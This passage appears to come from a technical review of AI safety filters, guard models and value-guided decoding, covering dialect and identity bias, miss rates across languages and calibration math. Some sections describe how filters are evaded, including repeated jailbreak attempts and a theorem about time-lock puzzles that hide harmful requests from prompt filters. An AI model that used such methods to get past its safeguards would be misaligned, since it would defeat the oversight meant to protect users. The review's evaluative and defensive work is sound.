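The disparity grew as GeDi's steering got stronger. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, and under strong steering it was almost 400 times as high. Measured as loss, the logarithm of perplexity, the gap grew from about 1.1 (ln 3) to about 6.0 (ln 400) per token.

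This ratio shows that GeDi steered away from the dialect much more strongly than from white-aligned English. It doesn't mean that GeDi's replies to speakers of the dialect were 400 times worse, because perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts tweets that people had already written, and GeDi makes many ordinary sentences very improbable. At GeDi's recommended strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, even though Krause and colleagues' raters had found its writing fluent.

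Crowdworkers' ratings give a better idea of what a user would notice. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models write 30 more tokens. Three people compared each continuation with one from unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered quality too, and quality consistently fell further for prompts in African American English. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi's continuations only half as often for African American English prompts as for white-aligned ones. GeDi continued one African American English prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

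With only 50 prompts per dialect, the size of the effect is uncertain. However, the effect has the same direction in the ratings and the perplexity results, and the ratings also cover the output filter, which the perplexity test left out.

### Training on filtered data

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained from scratch on filtered web text. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data increased the loss more for the sentences about women. Of the ethnic groups they tested, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, and it was already higher before filtering (5.53 compared with 4.77).

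They also used tweets in the two dialects as prompts. The table compares the unfiltered model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The automatic measure is Perspective API's toxicity probability, and the human measure is an average rating from 0 to 1.

| Model and measure | African American English prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, automatic | 0.72 | 0.59 |
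| Filtered, automatic | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Unfiltered, human | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, human | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective API measured more toxicity in text generated from prompts in African American English, both before and after filtering. The human raters found no clear difference, so some of the gap in Perspective API's scores may come from how it scores the dialect. But each figure from the human raters is based on 100 samples and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could have missed a small real difference.

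The clearest sign of bias against an identity word was how often "gay" appeared in outputs that scored above 0.5. The word appeared in 4.1% of these outputs from the unfiltered model, compared with 0.7% of all its outputs, and in 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

The increase could mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often. But as with other false positives after detoxification, the word's share would also rise if filtering removed much of the real abuse while the classifier kept reacting to the word. One of the researchers checked 50 of these continuations at random and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

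### How a small average loss can hide a missing topic

Average loss can reveal a bias, but it can also miss a severe one. Welbl and colleagues prove this for an output filter that keeps drawing texts until it accepts one. Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it. The probability that the system returns x is then

q(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

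Z is the filter's average acceptance rate over everything the model might write. It is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make q(x) smaller. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it follows that

q(x) ≥ ε × p(x)

The loss per token of a text with n tokens is the negative logarithm of its probability, divided by n. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by −n, which reverses the inequality, gives

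−ln q(x) / n ≤ −ln p(x) / n − ln(ε) / n

Filtering can therefore raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. For ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the limit is 1.386/100, or about 0.014. That is about 0.4% of the loss of 3.41 for sentences about actors, and would be easy to dismiss as noise.

The effect on what users see could be much larger than the effect on the loss. Suppose a filter accepts only a quarter of texts about gay people but all other texts. If texts about gay people made up 5% of the model's output before filtering, they would make up 1.3% afterwards. The loss per token would hardly change because the filtering adds to the loss only once per text, and that increase is averaged over 100 tokens. Even if the filter accepted one such text in 100 million, which would practically eliminate the topic, the loss on those texts would rise by only about 0.18 per token.

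Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss is evidence of bias, but a small gap is not evidence of fairness. A more direct check is to generate many texts with and without the safeguard and count how often each topic appears.

### Newer filters and guard models

Two audits seem to conflict on Google's commercial filter. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four services flagged comments about different groups. The differences between groups were smallest for Google's service and largest for OpenAI's, especially for sexual orientation. But *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five services in which Google's often did worst. In one test with 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

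The two results are compatible. Achara and Chhabra measure whether a filter flags every group at the same rate, so a filter that flags nearly everything will score well. Google's service did flag a larger share of comments than the others in their test. An audit should therefore report each group's false positive rate as well as the differences between groups. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also found that the services often relied on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

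Guard models could in principle do better because they are built on language models that can interpret a whole sentence. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested several on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Members of these groups had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that it expressed pride or closeness within the group. They judged about 59% to be reclaimed, and Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma were right no more often than a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be.

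WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur. It was designed to check requests to chatbots but was tested here on social media posts, so the result may exaggerate how poorly it would perform in its intended role. Llama Guard 3 classified most uses of both kinds as hate. Across the systems tested, agreement with the human labels was lowest for the slur against Black people, where it was close to or below chance.

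Sabadin and colleagues used short, harmless test sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and replies that quote hateful remarks to reject them. The next table shows how often four systems flagged these sentences. It also gives the AUC, the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swear words.

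| System | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | AUC, English | AUC, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 43.4% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 28.7% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 69.0% | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Individual native speakers reached the equivalent of 0.99 in English and 0.86 in Arabic. The larger guards came much closer to these scores in English than in Arabic, so a guard chosen for its English score could perform much worse for Arabic speakers. PolyGuard was best at separating hateful from harmless sentences in English, but it also flagged more harmless ones than any other guard. A higher threshold might correct many of those false positives, though it would also let more hate through.

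These rates are far higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the sentences are deliberate look-alikes. The guards were also working outside their intended task, and all three researchers are connected to a company that sells a different approach to detection. The English sentences come from a public 2021 test suite, so they allow a rough comparison over time. Four earlier systems wrongly flagged about 60% to 82% of the suite's reclaimed slurs. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged 52%, a modest improvement. It also flagged about 65% of the counterspeech (replies that reject hate).

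A high toxicity score for counterspeech is sometimes correct. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) removed quoted passages from counterspeech and replaced common slurs with "person", and the measured toxicity hardly changed. Some people evidently answer hate with insults of their own, which a toxicity classifier should detect.

### Attempted remedies

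Having members of a community label its language may remove some of the mistakes outside annotators make, but it will not produce a single correct label for each post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers to label the 300 posts. Agreement was low on every question. It was highest on whether a use was derogatory, where it ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 for the three slurs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

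One reason is that a post does not show who wrote it. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report each post if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author did not. Perspective API in effect scored posts containing the slur against Black people as if the author were not Black. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who said yes by 0.42 on average when the author was assumed to be Black, but by only 0.14 when the author was assumed not to be.

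Giving the classifier information about the author might help, but someone would have to collect that information. In their review of Perspective API, Hartmann and colleagues warn that this would mean holding more personal data about the people least able to bear the risk.

The user's request may often be enough to judge whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable in a chatbot's output. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own and so should not use reclaimed slurs, though they accept exceptions for some applications. Correcting the spelling in a user's post is one plausible exception, because the slur was already in the user's text. An exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the reply, can check whether it was without knowing the user's race or sexuality.

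Another remedy is to explain reclaimed language in the guard's instructions. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the new wording probably made the guard less likely to flag real abuse. Definitions in the prompt also helped GPT-4o but made an older Llama model less accurate.

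Adjusting the threshold is easier, but it may not remove the disparity. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested the open classifier toxic-bert and found that it was harsher on one dialect than another at every setting. A higher threshold would reduce false positives for both groups, but one group would still have more.

Training on the dialect itself looks more promising, although the evidence comes from a related task, emotion detection. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one model's false positive rate rose from 25% on tweets with few features of African American English to 60% on tweets with many. Further training that took the dialect into account made predictions fairer on such text without causing major errors elsewhere. Whether the same approach would work for a guard model is an open question.

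### How to tell whether the gap has closed

The gap has not closed for reclaimed slurs, counterspeech or speakers of less well-served languages. It is less clear whether the gap remains for African American English, because neither Chance and Chang nor Sabadin and colleagues gave the guards the same sentence in two English dialects. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a suitable way to test language models that judge toxicity, which is to rewrite a statement in another dialect and check whether the verdict changes.

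Researchers could test a chatbot's safeguards in this way by asking people who speak both dialects to write pairs of requests with the same meaning. They would run each pair with and without the safeguard and compare how often it blocked harmless answers in each dialect. Steered decoding may degrade an answer without blocking it, so speakers of the dialect would also rate whether the answers were accurate and complete. The test set should include abusive messages in both dialects, since a safeguard could equalise its false positives by failing to detect abuse in one of them.

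Such a test needs more examples than most of the tests described above used. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that detecting a group with a 20% error rate when the others have 10% takes about 200 cases per group, and that detecting a 15% rate would take about 800. With 800 harmless requests per dialect and an error rate of 10% in both, the margin of error on the difference would still be about 3 percentage points. For a filter that flags one exchange in 2,000, like Anthropic's latest, detecting twice that rate in one dialect would take about 47,000 ordinary exchanges per dialect, the same number per group as the user trial proposed earlier.

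## What harmful text still gets through?

Safeguards miss some harmful text because it is hostile without containing an offensive word, uses coded or new slang, or is in a language with little training data. They can also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, and some users deliberately try to evade them. Researchers have measured miss rates for polite hostility and for many languages, but they have far less data on slang, long conversations and everyday use.

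HaloGuard 2.0, a leading guard from Lenin and colleagues, missed 19.5% of harmful responses across six English benchmarks. On one of them, WildGuardTest, it missed 30.1% while wrongly flagging only 4.9% of safe responses. Some text also passes because the policy allows it. HaloGuard's policy treats a rude reply as safe if it gives no practical help with causing harm, so an operator who wants to block insults in a chatbot's replies would need a separate toxicity check.

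### Hostility without offensive words

An insult can contain only harmless words, as in "People from that town are lovely, as long as nobody asks them to work." Researchers call such remarks implicit hate when they target people for their religion or ethnicity. A word-list filter has no flagged words to match, and a classifier trained mainly on slurs and swearing has few cues for detecting them.

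In the experiment that produced the false positives described earlier, Sabadin and colleagues also tested five systems on about 140 implicitly hateful sentences in each of eleven languages. The table shows the share of these sentences each system missed.

| System | English | Eight other languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 60.7% | 54.3–85.0% | 100% | 100% |
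| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 18.6–54.3% | 51.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.0% | 19.3–42.1% | 49.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.3–24.3% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.7% | 1.4–5.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed only one harmful English sentence, but partly because it flagged so much, including most of the similar harmless sentences. The larger Qwen3Guard missed more harmful sentences but flagged far fewer harmless ones. The team gave the guards each sentence as a user's request, so miss rates could differ for chatbot replies.

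Smaller guards can do no better than chance. *HatePrototypes* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 52.1 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on a collection of biased posts, and 49.5 for the 3-billion-parameter BLOOMz-Guard on a collection of implicit hate. Random guessing on an evenly split collection would score 50. Classifying the same texts from the guards' internal representations instead of their verdicts raised the scores to 70.3 and 60.9. The representations evidently contained information about implicit hate that was not reflected in the verdicts, so better training might reduce misses without a larger model.

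### The DExperts replication

Steering may have the same weakness. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) replicated DExperts, which steers with a toxic and a non-toxic model, on GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters). They tested explicit toxicity with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and implicit hate with prompts from ToxiGen, generating one continuation per prompt. They used a subset of each dataset but did not report its size.

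On RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of the unsteered continuations scored at least 0.5 for toxicity, and none did with DExperts. On ToxiGen, 1.5% of the steered continuations still scored at least 0.5, which Surana and colleagues describe as a sign of "brittleness".

A failure rate of 1.5% on prompts meant to provoke hate doesn't support that word, because it is lower than unsteered GPT-2's 4.2% on ordinary prompts. The team never ran unsteered GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so we can't tell how much DExperts helped there. They also allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which gives each continuation more chance to include something toxic.

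The missing sample sizes also matter because the difference between the tests could be due to chance if the samples were small. With 200 prompts in each test, a 1.5% failure rate would mean three failures. If the true failure rates were equal, all three would fall in the ToxiGen test about 12% of the time. With 1,000 prompts in each test, the result would be 15 failures against none, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

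The scoring is a bigger problem. It relied entirely on Perspective API, which the paper acknowledges may have difficulty detecting implicit hate. If the API detected only one in ten hateful continuations, the true failure rate would be 15%.

DExperts is probably weak against implicit hate, but the 98.5% figure is not good evidence of this. Shao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, is better evidence because it included an unsteered baseline. On ToxiGen prompts, DExperts lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability by only 11%, compared with about 75% for GPT-2 Large in the original test on RealToxicityPrompts.

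Surana and colleagues also found that DExperts increased the average generation time from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold increase probably comes from their implementation. On ToxiGen the average was 3.2 seconds, which they attribute to DExperts needing more computation for difficult prompts. But the method does the same calculation for every token, and generating 30 tokens instead of 20 would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

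### Coded language and new slang

Coded language replaces a slur with an expression that seems harmless to outsiders. Surana and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified metaphorical hate as harmless. New slang is also hard to detect because an expression may acquire its hostile meaning after the classifier was trained.

Fixed test sets can't measure this. The English sentences in the table have been public since 2021, and some of the systems may have been trained on them, which would make their miss rates look too low. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data and refreshing them on a schedule. A direct test would collect hostile expressions that appeared after a guard's training and compare how often it misses them with how often it misses older expressions of the same meaning.

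### Languages with little training data

A larger guard model doesn't necessarily protect every language better. In Arabic, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed more implicit hate than the smaller version. In Hindi, the larger model flagged 23% of the hateful sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. An audit that reported only false positives would rank Hindi as the model's best language.

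Chance alone can create large gaps between languages in small tests. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulation, ten languages had 100 cases each and the same 10% error rate, yet the best and worst results differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates for English and Hindi differed by 68.6 points. Chance would have produced a gap of about 23.5 points in that test, so most of the gap is real.

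Lenin and colleagues found a smaller gap with a multilingual version of HaloGuard, which they trained on conversations in 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. The false positive rate also rose, from 4.7% in English to 12.8% in Hindi, so changing the threshold for Hindi would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The highest miss rates come from a test of unfamiliar rules. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, extracted safety rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings and generated responses that were designed to be borderline. Nine of the eleven existing guards they tested caught less than a quarter of the harmful responses, and the largest Qwen3Guard caught 3%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each response, caught 44% without flagging any safe ones.

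These are not miss rates for ordinary text. Most of the guards had no access to the rules. Five language models assigned the labels, and people agreed with them 81.6% of the time in a sample of the benchmark. The languages include English, French and German, so the results reflect how guards handle unfamiliar policies more than a shortage of training data.

The model behind a filter may also produce more harmful text in some languages, which leaves more for the filter to catch. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a filter. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful requests in English, but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If a filter missed 22% of those unsafe answers, about 2% of the requests in these five languages would still get a harmful reply.

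Some models are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and this was true of 22. An operator therefore needs to test its own model and filter together in each language it serves.

### Long conversations and deliberate evasion

A filter that scores each reply separately can miss harm that comes from the pattern of a conversation. If every reply scores between 0.1 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the filter will never act, even if the replies are harmful together.

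Sabadin and colleagues give the example of grooming, which relies heavily on praise, small talk and requests for secrecy. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise. Only the sender and the rest of the conversation distinguish the two. They knew of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language, so there is no miss rate to report. Lenin and colleagues list scoring whole conversations as future work.

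With enough effort, testers have found ways past deployed filters, and outside experts got past one version of Anthropic's exchange classifier. An average miss rate understates the risk of deliberate evasion because a determined user can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300) and can then repeat whatever worked. Lenin and colleagues run a weekly contest and retrain their guards on the successful attacks. This should shorten the useful life of each method, but it can't show that no working methods remain.

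### A theoretical limit on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety. Their main theorem covers prompt filters with much less computing power than the model. Two other theorems cover more powerful prompt filters, but assume that the model actively cooperates with malicious users. Their theorem about output filters applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model.

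The proofs of the main theorem and the output-filter theorem both use a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set number of steps, one after another, to solve. The puzzle consists of a number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q, and a starting number r. To solve it, a computer squares r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

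solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. With r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2^4 = 16. Anyone without the primes has to do all ten squarings. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a far larger t.

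In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, an innocent-looking prompt hides a harmful request behind a puzzle that takes time to solve. The model has enough time to solve it and comply. A filter that must decide much sooner can't solve it, and they prove that it also can't reliably distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that the puzzle is secure, that innocent prompts are varied, and that someone has built the model to look for these puzzles.

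The limit on the filter's computing power is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters as working under tight limits on time and computation, and Anthropic's latest filter needs about 1% of the computing power of the model it protects. The purpose-built model is much less realistic. Ball and colleagues concede that it may seem contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that cryptographers first considered artificial.

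In their proof about output filters, Ball and colleagues start with any model whose outputs are sufficiently varied and construct a second model from it. The second model's outputs count as harmful under a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. The proof therefore requires harm that no efficient inspection can detect.

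Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Toxic language is usually closer to this case, because people can recognise it by reading it. The theorem is more relevant to text like their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

Ball and colleagues say that decades of cryptographic experience suggest the puzzle is secure, but that nobody has proved it. Like RSA encryption, the puzzle relies on n being hard to factor. With a fast way to factor such numbers, anyone, including the filter, could find the primes and use the shortcut.

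A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle. Cryptographers have built other puzzles that should resist quantum attacks, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with those puzzles. Breaking the puzzle would invalidate the proof, but it would not provide a filter that catches all harmful text.

The theorems also don't estimate how much a filter misses in ordinary use. They prove that certain models can exist, not that any company has deployed one. They are consistent with a filter that misses one harmful output in a billion and with one that misses half. The actual rate depends on what users ask, what the model writes and which mistakes the filter makes, and the proofs include none of these.

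### Measuring misses in deployment

To learn its filter's miss rate, a company would need people to review samples of what the filter passed and what it blocked. If M harmful responses got through and the filter stopped B harmful ones, then

miss rate = M / (M + B)

The number of harmful responses a filter misses is hard to estimate because they are rare among the responses that pass. Suppose a filter passes 10 million responses, and a second, more sensitive classifier marks 100,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers check 5,000 of the suspicious responses and find 40 harmful, which implies about 800 in that group. They also check 5,000 of the other 9.9 million and find none. At a 95% confidence level, the rate in this larger group could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or about 5,900 harmful responses. To lower that limit to 800, reviewers would have to check about 37,000 responses from the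 larger group and still find none harmful. They can't skip the larger group, because it contains any harmful responses that both the filter and the second classifier missed.

The reviewers should be native speakers who know the local slang, and they should see whole conversations. Language models could do some of the sorting, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that human oversight remains necessary, especially for subtle harms. The company could publish the rates for each language without releasing any conversations. It would still have to test deliberate evasion separately, because a sample of ordinary traffic may contain very few skilled attempts.

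## Can a safeguard leave harmless responses alone?

A safeguard can leave almost all harmless responses alone and still be wrong most of the time when it acts, because harmful responses are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is harmful and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones. If it also blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless responses, it adds 999 false positives, and only about 9% of the blocked responses are harmful. If it blocks only 0.05% of the harmless responses, it adds about 50 false positives, and about 66% of the blocked responses are harmful.

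The same effect makes high toxicity scores less reliable as toxic text becomes rarer. Catching every harmful response instead of 95% would raise the 9% by less than half a percentage point, and only a much lower false positive rate would raise it substantially.

Published false positive rates are often above 1%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested HERALD, a classifier that checks requests, on seven sets of ordinary tasks. HERALD wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of the tasks on average, depending on the underlying model. It flagged none of the code or school mathematics problems, but 3% to 6% of a set of everyday instructions. At a false positive rate of 5%, only about 2% of the blocked responses in the example would be harmful.

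Some of these errors may come from bad labels. *GLiGuard* attributes a notable portion of its guard's false positives to texts that the benchmark arguably should have labelled harmful. But *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier version of Lenin and colleagues' guard, reports that 97% of the smaller model's false positives were genuine mistakes. Correcting the labels still lowered its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%, mainly because many texts labelled harmful were harmless, which enlarged the pool of harmless texts.

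Benchmarks contain far more sensitive material than ordinary traffic, so safeguards usually have higher false positive rates on them than a typical user would experience. Anthropic's latest exchange classifier, for example, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

### Three ways to use a value function

A method that steers only when necessary needs to estimate whether the response will end up safe. A value function V gives the probability that it will if the model continues without interference. Before the first word, V equals p, the prompt's overall chance of a safe response. After the last word, V is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is not.

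Nobody can calculate V exactly for a real model, so researchers train a small network to estimate it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the model writes many complete responses, a judge labels each one, and the network learns to predict the label from every partial version. The other method trains the network to make its estimate at each step agree with its estimates one word later. The network can then learn from responses that other models or people wrote, but training requires the original model's word probabilities.

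The look-ahead methods described earlier multiply each word's probability by its value. A common alternative reweights every word exponentially:

new probability ∝ P(word) × e^(λV)

A larger λ favours safer words more strongly. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a score to the model's own score for each word instead. Their method considers only the model's most likely words, and in its basic version it always picks the one with the highest total:

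score = P(word) + w × V

Instead of V, the original ARGS used a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. GPT-4 rated the answers ARGS produced with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B at least as good as ordinary ones for 64.33% of prompts. The answers strayed from the prompt when w was too large.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule, which removes every word whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If no likely word falls below the threshold, the filter doesn't affect the model's choice.

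The table uses invented numbers to compare the three rules. A user has asked how to deal with a noisy neighbour, and the model has written "You could".

| Next word | Original probability | Value | Reweighted, λ = 2 | ARGS score, w = 1 | Filtered, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| confront | 40% | 0.80 | 35.7% | 1.20 | 42.1% |
| ask | 30% | 0.95 | 36.1% | 1.25 | 31.6% |
| write | 25% | 0.90 | 27.2% | 1.15 | 26.3% |
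| threaten | 5% | 0.05 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 0% |

Reweighting makes "ask" slightly more likely than "confront", although both would probably lead to a safe answer. It also leaves a 1% chance of "threaten". ARGS always picks "ask". The filter removes "threaten" and keeps the other three words in their original proportions.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering is the smallest change that keeps every word below the threshold out of the response. They measure the size of a change by its KL divergence, which is 0 when the new probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they move apart:

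KL = sum over all words of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

In the example, each remaining word's probability grows by a factor of 1/0.95, so the KL divergence is ln(1/0.95), or 0.051. Giving the missing 5% entirely to "confront" would also satisfy the constraint, but would raise the KL divergence to 0.053.

The general proof splits the KL divergence of any permitted set of probabilities into two parts. The first is ln(1/Z), where Z is the total original probability of the words that pass (0.95 here). It is the same however the method distributes probability among those words. The second measures how far the set is from the filtered probabilities, so it is 0 only if the two match exactly.

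Reweighting also changes the probabilities as little as possible, but it meets a weaker requirement, that the *average* value of the next word reaches a set level. In the example, the average is already 0.83. If the required level were 0.8, no change would be needed, and "threaten" would keep its 5%. In practice, developers usually fix λ in advance, so reweighting alters the probabilities even when the average is high enough.

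### A limit on unnecessary interventions

A value filter can still disturb a response that would have ended safely. An answer about overdoses may look dangerous halfway through a sentence and then turn to prevention. If the value dips below the threshold on the way, the filter changes the answer unnecessarily. For an exact value function, Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on how often this happens:

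share of safe responses disturbed ≤ c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

The average covers the prompts that led to the safe responses. With c = 0.1, the first factor is 1/9. If every prompt has a 95% chance of a safe response, the limit is 1/9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.6%. If the chance is 50%, the limit is about 11%. For a prompt with a 5% chance, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

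The proof uses the fact that V is a martingale, which means that the next word leaves it unchanged on average. For example, if V is 0.8 and the model has two equally likely next words, one might raise V to 0.9 and the other lower it to 0.7, but the average is still 0.8.

Einbinder and colleagues apply the idea to the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, divided by their starting value. Among responses that end safely, this ratio is also a fair game. It starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, like the money of a gambler who enters a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt. That gambler has at most a 1 in k chance of ever holding k dollars. At p = 0.95, the odds start at about 0.053. They are 9 when V is 0.1, so the ratio must reach 171 for V to fall that low. The chance of that is at most 1 in 171, which is the 0.6% in the example above.

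With an exact value function, any positive threshold would also prevent unsafe endings, as long as the prompt's value starts above that threshold. The filter would remove any word that made the response unsafe, because that word would have a value of 0. At least one other word would always pass, because the current value is the average of the possible next values, which cannot all be below their average. An operator could therefore choose a tiny threshold, disturb almost no safe responses and still prevent every unsafe one. Real systems face a trade-off between these goals because their value estimates contain errors.

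Einbinder and colleagues' estimates distinguished safe from unsafe responses well, but the probabilities were off by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average. An estimate can also fall without good reason, so it need not be a fair game, and the theoretical limit no longer applies.

The team therefore sets the threshold by calibration. They take safe responses that the model wrote to prompts outside the training data and record the lowest estimated value each one reached. They choose the highest threshold that would have disturbed no more than a permitted share of these responses. For one dataset, they had about 860 responses and wanted to disturb no more than 5%, so they allowed the threshold to disturb at most 42, slightly under 5% to allow for chance. Calibration works even with a poor estimator, although the threshold may then have to be so low that the filter prevents little harm.

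The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Results from another safeguard, Li and Zhan's OutGuard, suggest that a change in data can lead to more safe responses being blocked. On datasets it had not been trained on, OutGuard wrongly blocked 20.8% of safe cases with LLaVA and 25.6% with Qwen 3.5, roughly three to four times the rates on its main test.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so a filter could meet a 5% limit overall while disturbing 4% of safe responses in one dialect and 15% in a less common one. To check each group separately, an operator would need enough calibration responses from each.

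### What the value filter did in practice

Einbinder and colleagues tested their method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, a small model Google released in 2026. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets with many harmful requests. They trained a small network on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 responses each, to estimate the value from the model's hidden states.

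The table shows results for two of the datasets at different limits on the share of safe responses that could be disturbed. "Unchanged" is the share of all responses that were identical to the original model's. The margins of error are roughly 3 to 5 percentage points for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness.

| Limit | HH-RLHF: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | BeaverTails: harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
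|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | – | 100% | 86% | – | 100% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 57.0% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 55.5% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 90.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 92.5% | 51.0% | 31.0% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 95.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |

At the 5% limit, the filter made the models no safer, although it apparently detected most unsafe responses. Out of 1,000 responses to HH-RLHF prompts, about 840 would have been safe without steering, and the filter should have changed at most 42 of those. It changed about 168 in total, so it must have changed roughly 126 of the 160 or so unsafe ones. The model apparently then usually produced another unsafe response. A low threshold makes this likely, because the filter accepts any word whose estimated chance of a safe ending is even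 slightly above it.

At the 45% limit, the filter prevented about 95 of the 160 unsafe responses. It changed 558 responses, at least 398 of which would have been safe anyway, so it made about four unnecessary changes for every unsafe response it prevented. On BeaverTails, the same calculation gives about nine. The changes did not necessarily make the responses worse, but the filter was far from leaving harmless responses alone.

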